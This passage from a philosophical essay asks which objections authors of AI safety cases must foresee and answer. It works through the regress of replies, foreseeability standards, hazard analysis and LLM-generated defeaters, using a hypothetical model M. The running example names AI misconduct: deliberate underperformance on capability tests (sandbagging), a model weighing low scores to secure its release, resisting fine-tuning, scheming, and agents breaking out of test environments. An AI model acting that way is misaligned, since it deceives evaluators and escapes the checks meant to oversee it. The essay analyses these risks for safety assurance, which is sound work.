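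Johnson could have said that a paradigm argument needs replies, but that the replies can be ordinary arguments without tiers of their own. This position is consistent and would end the series after one round, but he would have to explain why the replies are exempt. His reason for the tier, that rational listeners wait to hear the author's answers, applies equally to a reply whenever the audience knows of an objection to it. Many replies need no further defense because nobody seriously doubts them. But the developer's claim that fine-tuning would have exposed M is at least as controversial as anything in its original argument, so it isn't exempt. Hansen's rejoinder therefore succeeds against disputed replies, which are the ones that matter most in a safety case.

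Johnson also compares the dialectical tier with the core argument. People can ask for reasons for any premise, and then for reasons for those reasons, yet nobody concludes that a good argument needs infinitely many premises. Johnson thinks that whatever prevents a regress there will also prevent one in the dialectical tier. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the regress is a problem only for his theory. But he does not say what prevents it, and the two cases differ. Authors usually choose premises that their audience already accepts, but their replies address what the audience doubts, so the audience is more likely to ask for further support for a reply than for a premise.

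Finally, he proposes to specify more carefully what belongs in the dialectical tier, and allows that some arguments may carry no duty to respond. This seems the most promising part, since a principled account of which replies carry no further duty would be a stopping rule. In 2002, however, he called the question of which objections an author should address "uncharted territory".

### Premises that need no defence

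Philosophers have known a similar regress since antiquity. As Aikin recounts, the sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued that anyone who keeps having to give reasons will end up with an unsupported claim, go on forever, or argue in a circle, and that none of these justifies anything. Aikin (2018), in *Dialecticality and Deep Disagreement*, presents the problem as four claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true:

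- Only a reason that is itself justified can justify anything.
- A circular justification does not justify anything.
- Some beliefs are justified.
- Chains of justifying reasons are finite.

Each of the main responses gives up or modifies one of these claims. Foundationalists modify the claim about reasons, because they think some reasons need no support from further reasons. Coherentists modify the ban on circles, infinitists accept endless chains, and sceptics deny that any beliefs are justified.

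James Freeman gave a foundationalist answer to Govier in *Progress Without Regress on the Dialectical Tier* (2003). According to Aikin, Freeman holds that some reasons come from logical intuitions, experiences or ethical impulses and do not have to be arguments. A reply that ultimately rests on such a reason does not need another reply to support it.

A review of Freeman's book *Acceptable Premises* connects his view with presumption. A statement has a presumption in its favour at a given point in a discussion if the other person must either concede it or argue against it. A critic therefore can't continue the regress just by asking for more reasons. However, *Accepting Premises And Systems Of Belief* (2006) explains that, for Freeman, a basic premise that has withstood a challenge counts as reliable only for the time being, because someone may still raise a better challenge.

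In *Assertions Only?* (2013), Ben Bronner offers a different way to end a chain of reasons. He argues that people can defend an assertion without making another one. Suppose I say that my pocket watch is broken, and you ask why you should believe it. I show you the watch, which is visibly broken. You can't ask me to justify the watch, because a watch is neither true nor false. Another of Bronner's examples is the pianist Edward Steuermann, who met a man with an essay meant to prove that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. When Steuermann said that he did so himself, the man called him a liar. Steuermann could have settled the matter by playing some from memory.

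A developer can answer some objections to a safety case with a demonstration. If a critic says that M's test machines were connected to the internet (O4), the developer may be able to take an inspector to the machines and show that they have no network hardware. This is more convincing than another paragraph of argument and less likely to prompt a further objection.

But Bronner admits that showing the evidence does not help against someone who asks why it is relevant. You can look at my broken watch and still ask what it has to do with my claim. O1 and O2 are objections of this kind. Both accept M's scores and dispute only what the scores show, so the developer can't settle the dispute by pointing at the scores again.

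Freeman's approach also depends on both sides accepting the same basic premises. Aikin, discussing "deep disagreements" in which people share too little to settle the question by argument, points out that such premises end the regress only for the people who believe them. Suppose one safety researcher's basic premise is that a model's behaviour across thousands of tests reveals its abilities, while another's is that a sufficiently capable model could fool any test. The regress ends at a different premise for each researcher, and the board still has to decide between them.

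Practical need is one possible basis for choosing where to stop answering objections. Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, notes that courts presume innocence because they must reach a verdict and cannot wait for conclusive proof, but denies that philosophers need any such presumption, because no urgent problem depends on their answers. A board with a release date is more like the court, so it has good reason to treat some claims as settled. That reason does not determine which claims, however, and the board could equally presume that M is hiding its abilities until the developer shows otherwise.

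### Coherence and provisional stopping

A coherentist would say that the developer does not need to trace each reply back to a basic premise. Aikin describes how a system of beliefs can explain and predict events, and how people can revise its details as they learn more. At some point the coherence of the whole system becomes the answer to a challenge. For M, the developer could point out that the test scores, the training records and the results of similar but smaller models all agree. The critic can probably find a fault in each piece of evidence, but would then have to explain why all of it supports the same conclusion.

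This is a reasonable way to argue, and scientists do it constantly, but its value depends on how independent the pieces of evidence are. If M can recognise tests and deliberately does badly on them, low scores on fifty different tests will agree with each other and with the developer's theory. The agreement would be stronger evidence if some of the results came from a period when M could not have detected that it was being measured. The critic will therefore probably ask about independence next, and the developer will need to answer that too.

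Infinitists accept that the series has no end. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, foundationalists want a finite chain of reasons that does not repeat, coherentists allow a finite chain that repeats, and infinitists want an infinite chain that does not repeat. Not all infinitists require anyone to complete the chain. Bronner reports that, in the philosopher Peter Klein's view, an infinite chain would be necessary for the greatest possible justification but not for knowledge. Inusah (2020), in *The Regress Challenge, Infinitism and Rational Dialectics*, defends infinitism specifically as the best answer to the regress in discussions between people.

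Aikin suggests that it may not be absurd for people to have to reopen their arguments often, since every finite case leaves some critical questions unanswered. They stop for practical reasons, because they are tired, bored or hungry, or because the audience is persuaded, but they promise to continue if more questions arise. Govier also finds endless argument "not entirely unattractive" as a consequence, because she thinks few if any issues worth arguing about are ever settled for good, although she worries that students will find it exhausting.

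The promise to continue suits safety cases, which authors can revise. But stopping provisionally does not solve the problem in Dung's chain. If the developer and the critic stop because they are hungry, whether the core argument survives depends on who spoke last. On Aikin's view, stopping is honest because nobody pretends the question is closed. But the view gives the board no reason to act on its current answer, and continuing the argument later can't undo a release if the next objection turns out to be correct.

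Klein argues that only an infinitist can make a questioned claim more credible without being dogmatic, which would give infinitism an advantage. Turri, in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, replies that a foundationalist can do this equally well. If Turri is right, the developer can keep giving reasons as long as they are useful and still hold that some of its evidence needs no defence.

*The epistemic regress problem* is more pessimistic about all these solutions. It argues that sensations, premises that people treat as immune from doubt, endless chains of reasons and coherence all need either more reasons or some outside condition that looks arbitrary to the believer. For M, such a condition would be that fine-tuning does bring out hidden abilities. If it does, the scores are good evidence whether or not anyone can prove it. But the board wanted to know whether the condition holds,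 and it can't see that.

### Rescorla's harmless regress

The philosopher Michael Rescorla accepts that anyone can challenge any assertion, but thinks the resulting regress is harmless. In *Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009), he defends "dialectical egalitarianism", the view that speakers must defend every challenged assertion. Dialectical foundationalists, among whom he counts Adler, hold instead that some assertions need no defence against a mere request for reasons.

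Rhode sets out two of Rescorla's reasons for thinking the regress is harmless. First, the duty arises only when somebody makes a challenge, so a speaker does not owe infinitely many defences in advance, and a regress begins only if a critic never stops challenging. Second, such critics are rare. A speaker may fail to convince one, but Rescorla says this merely illustrates that "there is simply no reasoning with some people".

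Rescorla also distinguishes having a justified belief from being able to justify it to someone else, and he is a foundationalist about belief. A person who sees rain can know that it is raining, even if a stubborn companion rejects every reason they give. So an endless dispute does not show that nobody knows the answer.

Rescorla's first ground is convincing for ordinary conversation, but less so for the duty to answer foreseeable objections, because that duty applies before anyone raises a challenge. If the developer had to anticipate objections at every level, it would have to give the whole series of answers in advance, and Rescorla's first ground would not help.

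The second ground is also weaker here. Releasing a powerful AI model may affect millions of people, and some of them will object persistently. They can also generate objections with a language model, which does not get tired and costs very little to run. The developer wants to release M, so it is not a good judge of which critics are beyond reasoning with. The separation between belief and discussion helps the developer's staff, who may know that M is harmless, but the board has to rely on what the staff can show it.

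Still, Rescorla's critic asks "why?" after every answer, which takes no knowledge of the subject and can go on forever, whereas Govier's critic has to find something wrong. After A4, for example, the critic had to notice a difference between a model that people train to underperform and one that learns to do it by itself. Objections like this take some thought, and a critic can run out of them. In Dung's terms, a bare "why?" is not an attack, because it contains no argument against the reply.

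If authors have to answer only objections that come with reasons, the series no longer has to go on forever. The chain about O2 would end when competent people had looked for a fault in the developer's last reply and found none. They could still have missed one, but the developer would have a better reason to stop than a limit on the number of rounds.

The developer can also leave some objections for reviewers to raise. It already knows of O2 and of the possibility that M resisted fine-tuning, so it should deal with both before the board meets. It does not have to imagine every objection to A4 if reviewers can examine the experiment before the release and the developer has to answer what they find.

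## Which objections an author can be expected to foresee

M's developer knows of O1 to O4, but suppose nobody on its team had heard of sandbagging. Its safety case would then leave out O2, and the developer could truthfully say that its team had never thought of the objection. Most reviewers would think this a poor excuse, because safety researchers had already written about sandbagging. So an author can owe an answer to an objection they never thought of. But it would be unfair to blame the developer for missing an objection that nobody could have found before the release.

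### Four standards of foreseeability

One could hold an author responsible for foreseeing:

- the objections they did in fact think of (actual foresight);
- the standard objections, which other people have already put in print;
- whatever a competent person would find by a reasonable search;
- whatever someone could find only with the author's private information.

The least demanding standard requires authors to answer only the objections they actually foresaw, and an author who fails to meet it has the weakest excuse. But this standard gives authors a reason not to look for objections. A developer that never asked anyone to criticise its tests would have to answer fewer objections than a careful competitor.

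Johnson describes standard objections as those that have become prominent in the discussion of an issue. He takes an example from the philosopher Mark Kingwell, who suggests that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights may mention duties because its drafters expected critics to complain that it covered only rights. Johnson thinks we expect anyone who argues about an issue to deal with the standard objections.

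Johnson also says that if an issue is so new that nobody has raised any objections, the arguer has no obligation to answer any. Under this rule, safety cases for the newest systems would have the fewest objections to answer, because those systems have had the fewest critics, though they may be the most dangerous. Elsewhere in the same paper, Johnson is more demanding and notes that an arguer may be unaware of an objection they should have known about. To say which objections those are, he needs a standard that does not depend on what critics have already written.

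David Hitchcock, another philosopher of argument, proposed in unpublished comments that Johnson quotes that arguers should deal with all the objections they can reasonably suppose their audience will expect them to deal with. This is good advice for anyone who wants to persuade, but it would allow a weaker safety case for an audience that is less able to spot the gaps. A board that includes a security researcher will expect an answer to O2, while a board of accountants may not. The condition works better as an addition to the other standards than as a limit on them.

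The standard of a competent search resembles the philosopher Heather Douglas's account of scientists' responsibilities in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for harm they cause through recklessness or negligence, including harm that results from their errors. Reckless people knowingly take an unreasonable risk, while negligent people are unaware of such a risk but should have known of it. She expects scientists to foresee only what others in their field could reasonably have foreseen. On this view, a developer that knows of O2 and ignores it is reckless, and one that never looked into how models might fool its tests is negligent.

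The European Union's AI Act also covers more than the risks a provider actually foresees. It requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Because the definition repeats "reasonably foreseeable", it does not specify how hard a provider must look. The Act concerns risks, whereas O1 and O2 are faults in an argument. A provider could list every risk correctly and still argue badly that the risks are small.

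Private information complicates the comparison with other people in the field. In the transcript discussed earlier, M considers scoring low so that the developer will release it. No outsider, however competent, could find that transcript, but the developer could find it by searching its own files. The best test therefore seems to be what a competent person with access to the author's records would find in a reasonable search. The developer should at least search the transcripts for passages about tests and scores, which takes little effort, but it need not read every page M has produced.

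### How badly people foresee objections

Some evidence suggests that people who do not search for objections will miss many of them. In *The Skills of Argument*, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn reported interviews with 160 people aged 14 to 70, with and without a college education. As Govier recounts, the interviewers asked what causes school failure and unemployment, and why released prisoners return to crime. Kuhn chose these questions because they have no settled answer and no single method for finding one. Between 30 and 40 per cent of people could not state a theory different from their own when asked, and half could not state an objection to their own view. One person was sure that opponents "would have every argument in the book" but did not name any.

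Kuhn also sorted people by their beliefs about knowledge. Eighty-six entirely or mostly believed that experts know the facts, and they usually assumed that the experts agreed with them. Sixty-one entirely or mostly believed that everyone has their own view and that nobody can show it to be wrong. Only 13 believed that experts know more than others but can be mistaken, and that argument can give people good reason to change their minds. People in the two larger groups have little motive to look for objections, which may partly explain why so many could not produce one.

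Kuhn's study is limited evidence about people who write safety cases. Its subjects were members of the public answering interview questions about society, whereas engineers writing about a system they built have more knowledge, more time and colleagues to ask. Some subjects may also have had doubts they could not put into words on the spot. Johnson thinks the book is about explanation, not argument. Govier disagrees, but naming a rival cause of unemployment is certainly a different skill from finding a gap between a test score and a claim about safety. The study is good evidence that many people foresee objections badly when they rely on whatever comes to mind, but it does not show how well they would do with a method.

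Professionals have a different problem in that they often want a particular answer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, because developers may be trying to show that the system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. For example, M's developer might unknowingly choose proxy tasks that M is likely to fail. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, likewise warn that the people who check safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. Johnson recommends that arguers immerse themselves in the debate, but only up to a point, because knowledge and commitment can blind them to what a newcomer would see.

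### Starting from the harm

Johnson complains that many authors advise people to anticipate objections but few explain how. His simplest suggestions are to reread the argument critically, imagine being an opponent, and give a draft to a careful reader. Safety engineers have more systematic methods, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that they often deal with defeaters only implicitly, because they routinely question their own arguments. If an engineer dismisses an objection without writing it down, a reviewer can't check that decision.

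Engineers usually begin with the harm. Feakins and colleagues describe a process in which engineers first define the system and its setting, then identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and hazardous events, which can cause it. For each one, they estimate the probability and severity of the harm and try to remove the hazard or reduce the risk. They track findings and remaining work in a hazard log, and repeat the process for as long as the system exists.

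Feakins and colleagues find this work missing from safety cases based on tests of a finished model. In their comparison, an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. The criticism applies to M, whose safety case consists entirely of tests that M failed. AI developers have less control over what a model learns than engineers have over a wing, so they may have to rely more on tests, but they can still list hazards before choosing those tests.

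One way to make such a list is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes each part of a system and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to what that part is supposed to do. Suppose M's developer did this for its test environment. The team would apply "more" to the network and ask what happens if the machines have more access than intended, which leads to O4. It would apply "other than" to the scoring files and ask whether anything besides the scoring program can read or change them.

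Starting from the harm also reveals a gap in M's safety case that a reader could easily miss. The developer concludes that M cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, but the harm would be just as great if a criminal carried out the attack with M's help. None of O1 to O4 covers this gap.

The list still depends on which harms the team counts. Feakins and colleagues point out that some researchers consider only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only if it could cause harm on that scale, and who should decide. If M's developer counted only attacks above such a threshold, it might never consider a smaller attack on a hospital.

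### Checking each step of the argument

Another method is to go through the argument itself. Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters by what they challenge, which gives an author three questions to ask at each step:

1. Is there evidence that the claim is false?
2. Is there something wrong with the evidence for it?
3. If the evidence is accurate, does it support the claim?

To make the third question easier, they write down the assumption that connects each set of reasons to its conclusion. In one example, a developer claims that it would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. It supports this with time limits for detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. The seven-day total holds only if each stage begins as soon as the previous one ends. Writing down this assumption lets a reader ask what happens if the developer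 hesitates for three days between stages.

For M, the developer would have to write down at least these assumptions:

- A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the real attacks.
- Fine-tuning would bring out any ability that M was hiding.
- Nothing that people add to M after release will make it much more capable.

Denying them gives O1, O2 and O3. This fits Johnson's experience that most objections target something unstated and few target a specific premise. The question about the evidence leads to the part of O4 about the scores, since M might have accessed the scoring files. It would not reveal that a leak was dangerous regardless of the scores, because that danger is not part of the argument. The developer needs hazard identification to find it.

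### Earlier cases and outside challengers

Authors can also find defeaters in earlier safety cases. The template by Goemans and colleagues includes eight defeaters for a similar argument, and M's developer could check whether each applies to M. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper has a checklist that includes whether an argument is circular, as it would be if the evaluators designed a test on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability the test is meant to measure. The checklist also covers whether authors use a word such as "uplift" more strictly in their conclusion than in the supporting claims.

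*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this process to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The authors built on a published Google DeepMind safety case about scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing its own goals) and on an earlier review of that case. They withdrew an assumption about oversight that they had inherited. They also raised three challenges about timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in the system's capabilities while the safety claim is still in force, and code already shipped in products.

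So an author can reuse objections more safely than answers. A reused objection that does not apply wastes an hour or two, whereas a reused answer may depend on facts about a different company. Reuse also repeats earlier authors' oversights, such as the template's omission of O4. Authors can only reuse what others publish, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that AI developers do not currently give customers model safety cases that they could build on.

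They also suggest treating a decision-maker's "felt unease" as a way to discover defeaters. A board member who feels uneasy about M's scores without knowing why could try to work out the cause. Unease is weak evidence that something is wrong, but following it up may lead to an objection that others can examine.

The 2025 paper relies most on challengers, people whose job is to find fault. The authors compare the arrangement to a trial, in which a defence lawyer and a prosecutor are each biased but correct each other. In practice, they suggest:

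1. The organisation forms a team with varied expertise.
2. The team attacks its own argument. In a "pre-mortem", for example, it imagines that the safety case has failed and asks for the most likely reason.
3. Experts elsewhere in the organisation look for further defeaters.
4. Outside reviewers do the same.

The authors revise the safety case after each round of criticism. They report that reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch, and offer this as evidence that outside review helps. Someone involved in testing that safety case attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers not being strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe. This single favourable example does not show how often reviewers miss things. The comparison with a trial also has a weakness, since opposite biases may cancel out while the developer and its reviewers still share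 the same ignorance. If they all learned to test models from the same papers, they may overlook the same objection.

### Using language models to find defeaters

Language models can produce objections faster than human reviewers can. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied 171 AI-generated objections, or "defeaters", to two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The developers confirmed 25 per cent of them as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. If they judged correctly, a reader has to check about four objections to find a useful one, which is a modest amount of work when a missed error could kill someone. The true share could be higher, because the developers may have been reluctant to accept criticism of their own work.

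This result does not show how many important defeaters the model missed. That matters because, as *CoDefeater* (2024) explains, defeaters in a safety case are meant to reduce the risk of errors and missed edge cases. A researcher could compare a model's output with defeaters that people had already identified, but would still not know how many both had missed.

The 25 per cent figure also depends on who judges. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed scores that two safety experts gave to the same defeaters. The experts scored each one from 0 to 2 on how well it described what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay, and why it mattered. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

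κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of scores on which the experts agreed, and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each used each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts agreed on 42 of 75 scores (56 per cent) for why the cruise-control defeaters mattered. Both gave most defeaters the top score, so chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent agreement, and kappa was −0.024. The highest of the six kappas was 0.442, for where the problems in the cruise-control case lay.

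Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the scores are the same, so the negative value does not mean that the experts were guessing. But they disagreed often enough to make the standard of a competent search hard to apply, since two competent people may differ about whether a doubt describes a real problem. If one engineer at M's developer thinks a suggested objection has no substance, the developer should probably ask another engineer before deleting it.

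Rohlinger and colleagues also trained a classifier to score defeaters, using the ones the experts had agreed on. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But the defeaters that experts agree on are probably easier to judge, and a classifier that reproduces the experts' scores will also reproduce any mistakes they share.

A developer might want to go further and let a language model certify that an argument contains no errors. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) argues against this. The study took 112 short texts whose argument structure people had already mapped, inserted structural faults such as circular reasoning, and compared Gemini 3.7 Flash with an ordinary checking program. The paper argues that the language model cannot serve as the final check, however many faults it finds, because only the program guarantees its results, and only for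 the kinds of fault it covers. It also points out that a property goes unchecked if nobody has specified it. M's argument is neither circular nor incomplete in form, so it could pass every structural test of this kind and still be open to O1 and O2.

Some safety engineers doubt the whole approach. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for any science behind the "buzz" about such tools. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, Graydon has also criticised researchers for using "defeater" to mean hazards and failures as well as flaws in reasoning, and suggested that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. This worry is reasonable because a language model that reads only M's safety case can question the inference from scores to safety, but it can't discover an open network connection that the document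 doesn't mention.

### Applying the standards to M

*Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* acknowledges that no method guarantees that engineers will find every relevant defeater. A fair standard therefore has to cover how the developer searched as well as what it found. Suppose that M's developer finishes its safety case in October 2026.

| Objection | Already in print? | What a competent search would add | What only the developer could find |
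|---|---|---|---|
| O1: the tasks do not match real attacks | Yes | Skills that real attackers use and the tasks leave out | Tasks it tried and then dropped |
| O2: M underperformed on purpose | Yes | Signs that M can recognise tests | Transcripts in which M considers scoring low |
| O3: later tools will raise M's ability | Yes, in general terms | Existing tools that would help M | Its own plans for new tools |
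| O4: the test environment was not isolated | Yes, since July 2026 at the latest | Routes from the test machines to the internet or the scoring files | Network logs from the tests |

The developer has no excuse for missing O1 or O2, since anyone who read the template would find both. O2 may well be false, but it was still foreseeable. Barrett and colleagues (2025) had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert, estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. The estimate was 19 per cent for a model that schemes and bypasses fine-tuning, and between 62 and 73 per cent for the other seven. The figures barely changed when they repeated the exercise, but copies of one model can easily share the same mistake. Even if 19 per cent is right, a developer can foresee an objection that has a one-in-five chance of holding. Such estimates are more useful for ranking objections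 once someone has found them.

The developer can foresee O3 in outline but not in detail. It can't be expected to describe a tool that an outsider will invent next spring, but it should know if another of its teams plans to release software in December that lets M run programs for days at a time. A reviewer could not have discovered that plan, so the developer can't excuse omitting it by saying that no reviewer asked.

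The date matters most for O4. If the developer had finished its safety case in 2025 using the template, it would not have found this objection, although a HAZOP might have revealed it. After AI agents broke out of OpenAI's tests and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, only a very inattentive developer would miss it. An author therefore has to search for objections again when updating a safety case, because an omission that was excusable in one version may be negligent in the next.

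For most risk arguments, published objections matter more than private records. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also tried their method on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One part of the method, which they call external coherence, is to look for conflicts between an argument and outside sources and explain them. Anyone who argues that superhuman AI would kill everybody can find many such conflicts in published work. But a company that bases a warning on its own unpublished tests must also search its own records, as M's developer must.

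Reviewers can judge whether a search was reasonable only if the author keeps a record of it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down why each defeater was included or dismissed, the assumptions behind that judgement, and how much the defeater could weaken the argument. Such a record also helps reviewers spot authors who pad a safety case with weak defeaters to make it look thorough. If M's developer had considered O4 and dismissed it because an engineer said the machines were offline, a reviewer could learn from the record whom to ask and which cable to check.

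## Which foreseen objections require an answer

Suppose M's developer searches properly and finds forty objections. Some would ruin the safety case if they were correct, while others concern the label on a chart. The board has heard of only a few of the forty. The developer can't spend weeks on each objection, so it needs a way to choose which to answer that doesn't let it pick only the easy ones.

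### Good Cases and Exhaustive Cases

Govier first describes a standard that leaves nothing out. An author has an Exhaustive Case for a position at a time *t* if the author has:

1. given a cogent main argument, meaning that its premises are acceptable to the audience, relevant to the conclusion and together good grounds for it;
2. fairly and accurately described every objection that anyone raised before *t*, and every alternative position that anyone stated before *t*;
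3. for each objection, either rebutted it with a further cogent argument or amended the main argument or the position in response;
4. for each alternative position, either refuted it or revised their own position in response.

A developer can answer an objection equally well by refuting it or by amending the argument. If critics convince the developer of O3 (that later tools will raise M's ability), it can deal with O3 by limiting its conclusion to the tools that exist today.

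A Good Case also needs a cogent main argument and fair replies, but the author has to answer only the objections and alternatives that are significant at the time. Govier does not claim to have solved the problem of how to identify them, but she offers a rough guide. A significant objection is logically serious, meaning that if it held it would refute the position or show the argument to be worthless, and the audience takes it seriously, as far as the author can tell.

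Govier doesn't say exactly how the two marks combine. If an objection needed both to require an answer, the developer could ignore O1 (that the tasks do not match real attacks) whenever its board knew nothing about proxy tasks. But she also says that an author should answer an objection they consider silly if the audience finds it important, so the audience's interest seems to be enough by itself. Johnson (1997), in *Commentary on Govier*, took the audience's interest to be her whole test and raised two problems. First, members of an audience disagree, so an author needs to know whether one worried person is enough, or whether it matters who that person is. Second, nobody in the audience may have heard of a good objection.

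Govier considered an objective test, which would pick out objections by their truth and logical force alone. She rejected it partly because the dialectical tier exists to persuade a particular audience. She also argued that authors applying the test would have to rely on their own judgement of which objections are true or cogent, and would probably be biased in their own favour. An author who asks what other people take seriously has to consult someone else.

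Like Hitchcock's proposal that authors answer what their audience expects, this is a good reason to add objections to the author's list but not to remove any. If the developer knows that O1 is strong, the board's ignorance of it does not correct any bias. So the better reading of Govier's guide is that either mark is enough for an objection to require an answer.

On that reading, authors have to answer popular but empty objections. Govier accepts this even when an objection is influential only because the people behind it are rich, entertaining or well liked. An empty objection usually has a short answer. The developer could deal with the screenshot of M's supposed confession in a few sentences. The rule becomes a burden only when a popular mistake takes a long time to explain, which leaves the developer less time for O1.

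Govier counts an alternative position only if it contradicts the author's conclusion and someone in the audience holds it or might plausibly hold it. Which positions count therefore depends heavily on how the author words the conclusion. For example, a board member who would release M only to vetted security firms disagrees with the claim that the company should release M to everyone, which is what the board has to decide, but not necessarily with the claim that M cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided.

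Govier later proposed a simpler minimum, which Johnson calls "pragmatic minimalism". It requires an arguer to find one alternative position, one objection to the conclusion and one objection to the argument, and to answer them as carefully as possible. Johnson asks why the rule requires one of each and not two, and complains that it ignores how strong an objection is. The rule might work well for a student essay, but a developer could satisfy it by choosing the three items on its list that are easiest to answer.

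### Johnson's duty to answer everything

Johnson starts from the view that an author has a prima facie duty (one that holds unless something overrides it) to respond to everything that people direct at the argument. Besides his usual reasons about rational persuasion, he argues that it is civil to reply when someone responds to what you have said. He thinks the duty is rarely a burden, because most authors get fewer responses than they hope for.

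The duty to answer foreseeable objections applies only to authors who want to remain in the discussion, and its extent depends on the situation. An author should answer more objections in a book than in a ten-page conference paper. The duty is harder to escape for safety cases than for many risk arguments. Someone who has published a warning about AI can stop replying and leave the argument to others, but M's developer has to keep answering its board's questions while it still wants permission to release M.

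Some authors receive more objections than they could ever answer. Johnson accepts that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but he rejects three easy responses: answering no objections, answering only those the author can dispose of, and answering those the author finds most interesting. He mentions Martin Luther King, who wrote in his letter from Birmingham jail that if he answered all the criticism that crossed his desk, he would have no time for constructive work. King answered the clergymen he was writing to because he thought them sincere and of good will. Choosing objections this way is humane, but it can lead an author to answer mistaken critics and ignore an insincere one who has found a fatal flaw.

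Johnson says the duty to answer an objection is proportional to how much the objection could undermine the argument. To apply this, he sorts responses by whether they are negative, positive or neutral, and by whether they come with reasons.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Objections, difficulties, challenges | Criticisms, full critiques, alternative positions |
| Positive | Favourable comments | Favourable critiques |
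| Neutral | Questions, requests for clarification | The same, with an explanation |

Johnson says an overloaded author should answer full critiques first, then specific criticisms, objections, alternative positions, favourable critiques and finally everything else. He puts alternative positions after objections, even though they include reasons, because they often exist independently of the argument and take more work to answer. The extra work is a matter of the author's convenience rather than the danger to the argument, and he admits that considering it brings in factors his policy has not yet covered.

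The typology is of limited use for objections that nobody has raised yet. Johnson designed it for authors who have already received responses, in which the presence of reasons shows that a critic has done some work. When M's developer foresees O2, it decides whether to write one sentence about sandbagging or two pages with evidence. If the ranking depended on that choice, the developer could lower an objection's priority by describing it badly.

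### Strength, proximity and salience

In his 2007 paper, Johnson replaced the typology with three weights. On this account, an author's duty to answer an objection increases with the objection's strength, its proximity to the author's position, and its salience, or prominence in the debate. Johnson derived the weights from the image of a missile aimed at the argument. A weak missile does little damage even if it hits, and one from far away will probably miss. He conceded that he had yet to translate these metaphors into plain terms. In *Commentary on Johnson*, Finocchiaro (2007) remarked that the paper contained almost no argument for the weights, although he thought it unfair to demand one of such preliminary work.

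Strength is the easiest to translate, because Johnson had already said in *Responding To Objections* that a strong objection forces the author to change the substance of the argument. His example is a Canadian senator who denied that Windsor was grimy, citing its fine schools, its hard-working people and one of the best flower parks in Canada. A critic might object that the park grows mainly roses. This objection is weak, because the senator could say "rose gardens" instead and keep much the same argument. If the critic showed that the schools had been below the provincial standard for five years, the senator would have to give up a premise.

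This criterion is hard to use for choosing which objections to answer, because the author learns how much the argument must change only by trying to answer them. The developer can instead ask what it would have to change if the objection were correct, which restates Govier's first mark. Answering that question takes minutes instead of weeks and does not depend on whether the developer believes the objection. O1 is strong by this test because, if it were correct, the developer would have to give up premise 2.

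Proximity could mean how directly an objection bears on the argument as the author stated it. O1 denies a premise of M's safety case, whereas the general complaint that nobody understands neural networks would apply to every safety case for a large model. But that complaint might be the most serious objection, and if distance matters only because distant objections are less likely to damage the argument, proximity adds little to strength as a criterion.

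Salience matters because readers will probably have met a prominent objection and will wonder about it if the author doesn't address it. But salience is a poor guide to an objection's merit. O4 (that the test environment was not isolated) became much more prominent after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but a poorly isolated test network was just as serious a fault the month before.

An objection's strength also depends on how well someone has stated it. Finocchiaro describes Galileo defending the earth's motion in Rome in the winter of 1615–16, before fifteen or twenty guests at a time. According to a witness, Galileo added new reasons to his opponents' case before he refuted it. Finocchiaro considers this a virtue but not a duty. That seems right for a scholar whose opponents are in the room. For M's developer it is closer to a duty, because the developer often writes the only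 version of an objection that the board will see, and if that version is weak, a weak answer will look sufficient.

### Answering by type

An author can save work by answering each type of objection once. This also helps with objections nobody has made yet, because, as Johnson points out, an author can generally foresee their types.

Defenders of "guaranteed safe AI" propose passing an AI system's outputs through a verifier, which checks them against a safety specification using a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. Critics had objected in writing, in a recorded talk, in private conversations and on social media. The defenders' published reply groups these objections into six types, three about whether the design could work at all and three about whether other research would be a better use of resources. Each type includes one or more specific objections, usually with a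 quotation from a critic.

One type is that nobody can build a good enough model of the world, and it has three versions:

- A guarantee about a model is not a guarantee about the world.
- The model would need impossibly complete data about starting conditions.
- Engineers have verified software, but physical processes such as landing on Mars are far harder.

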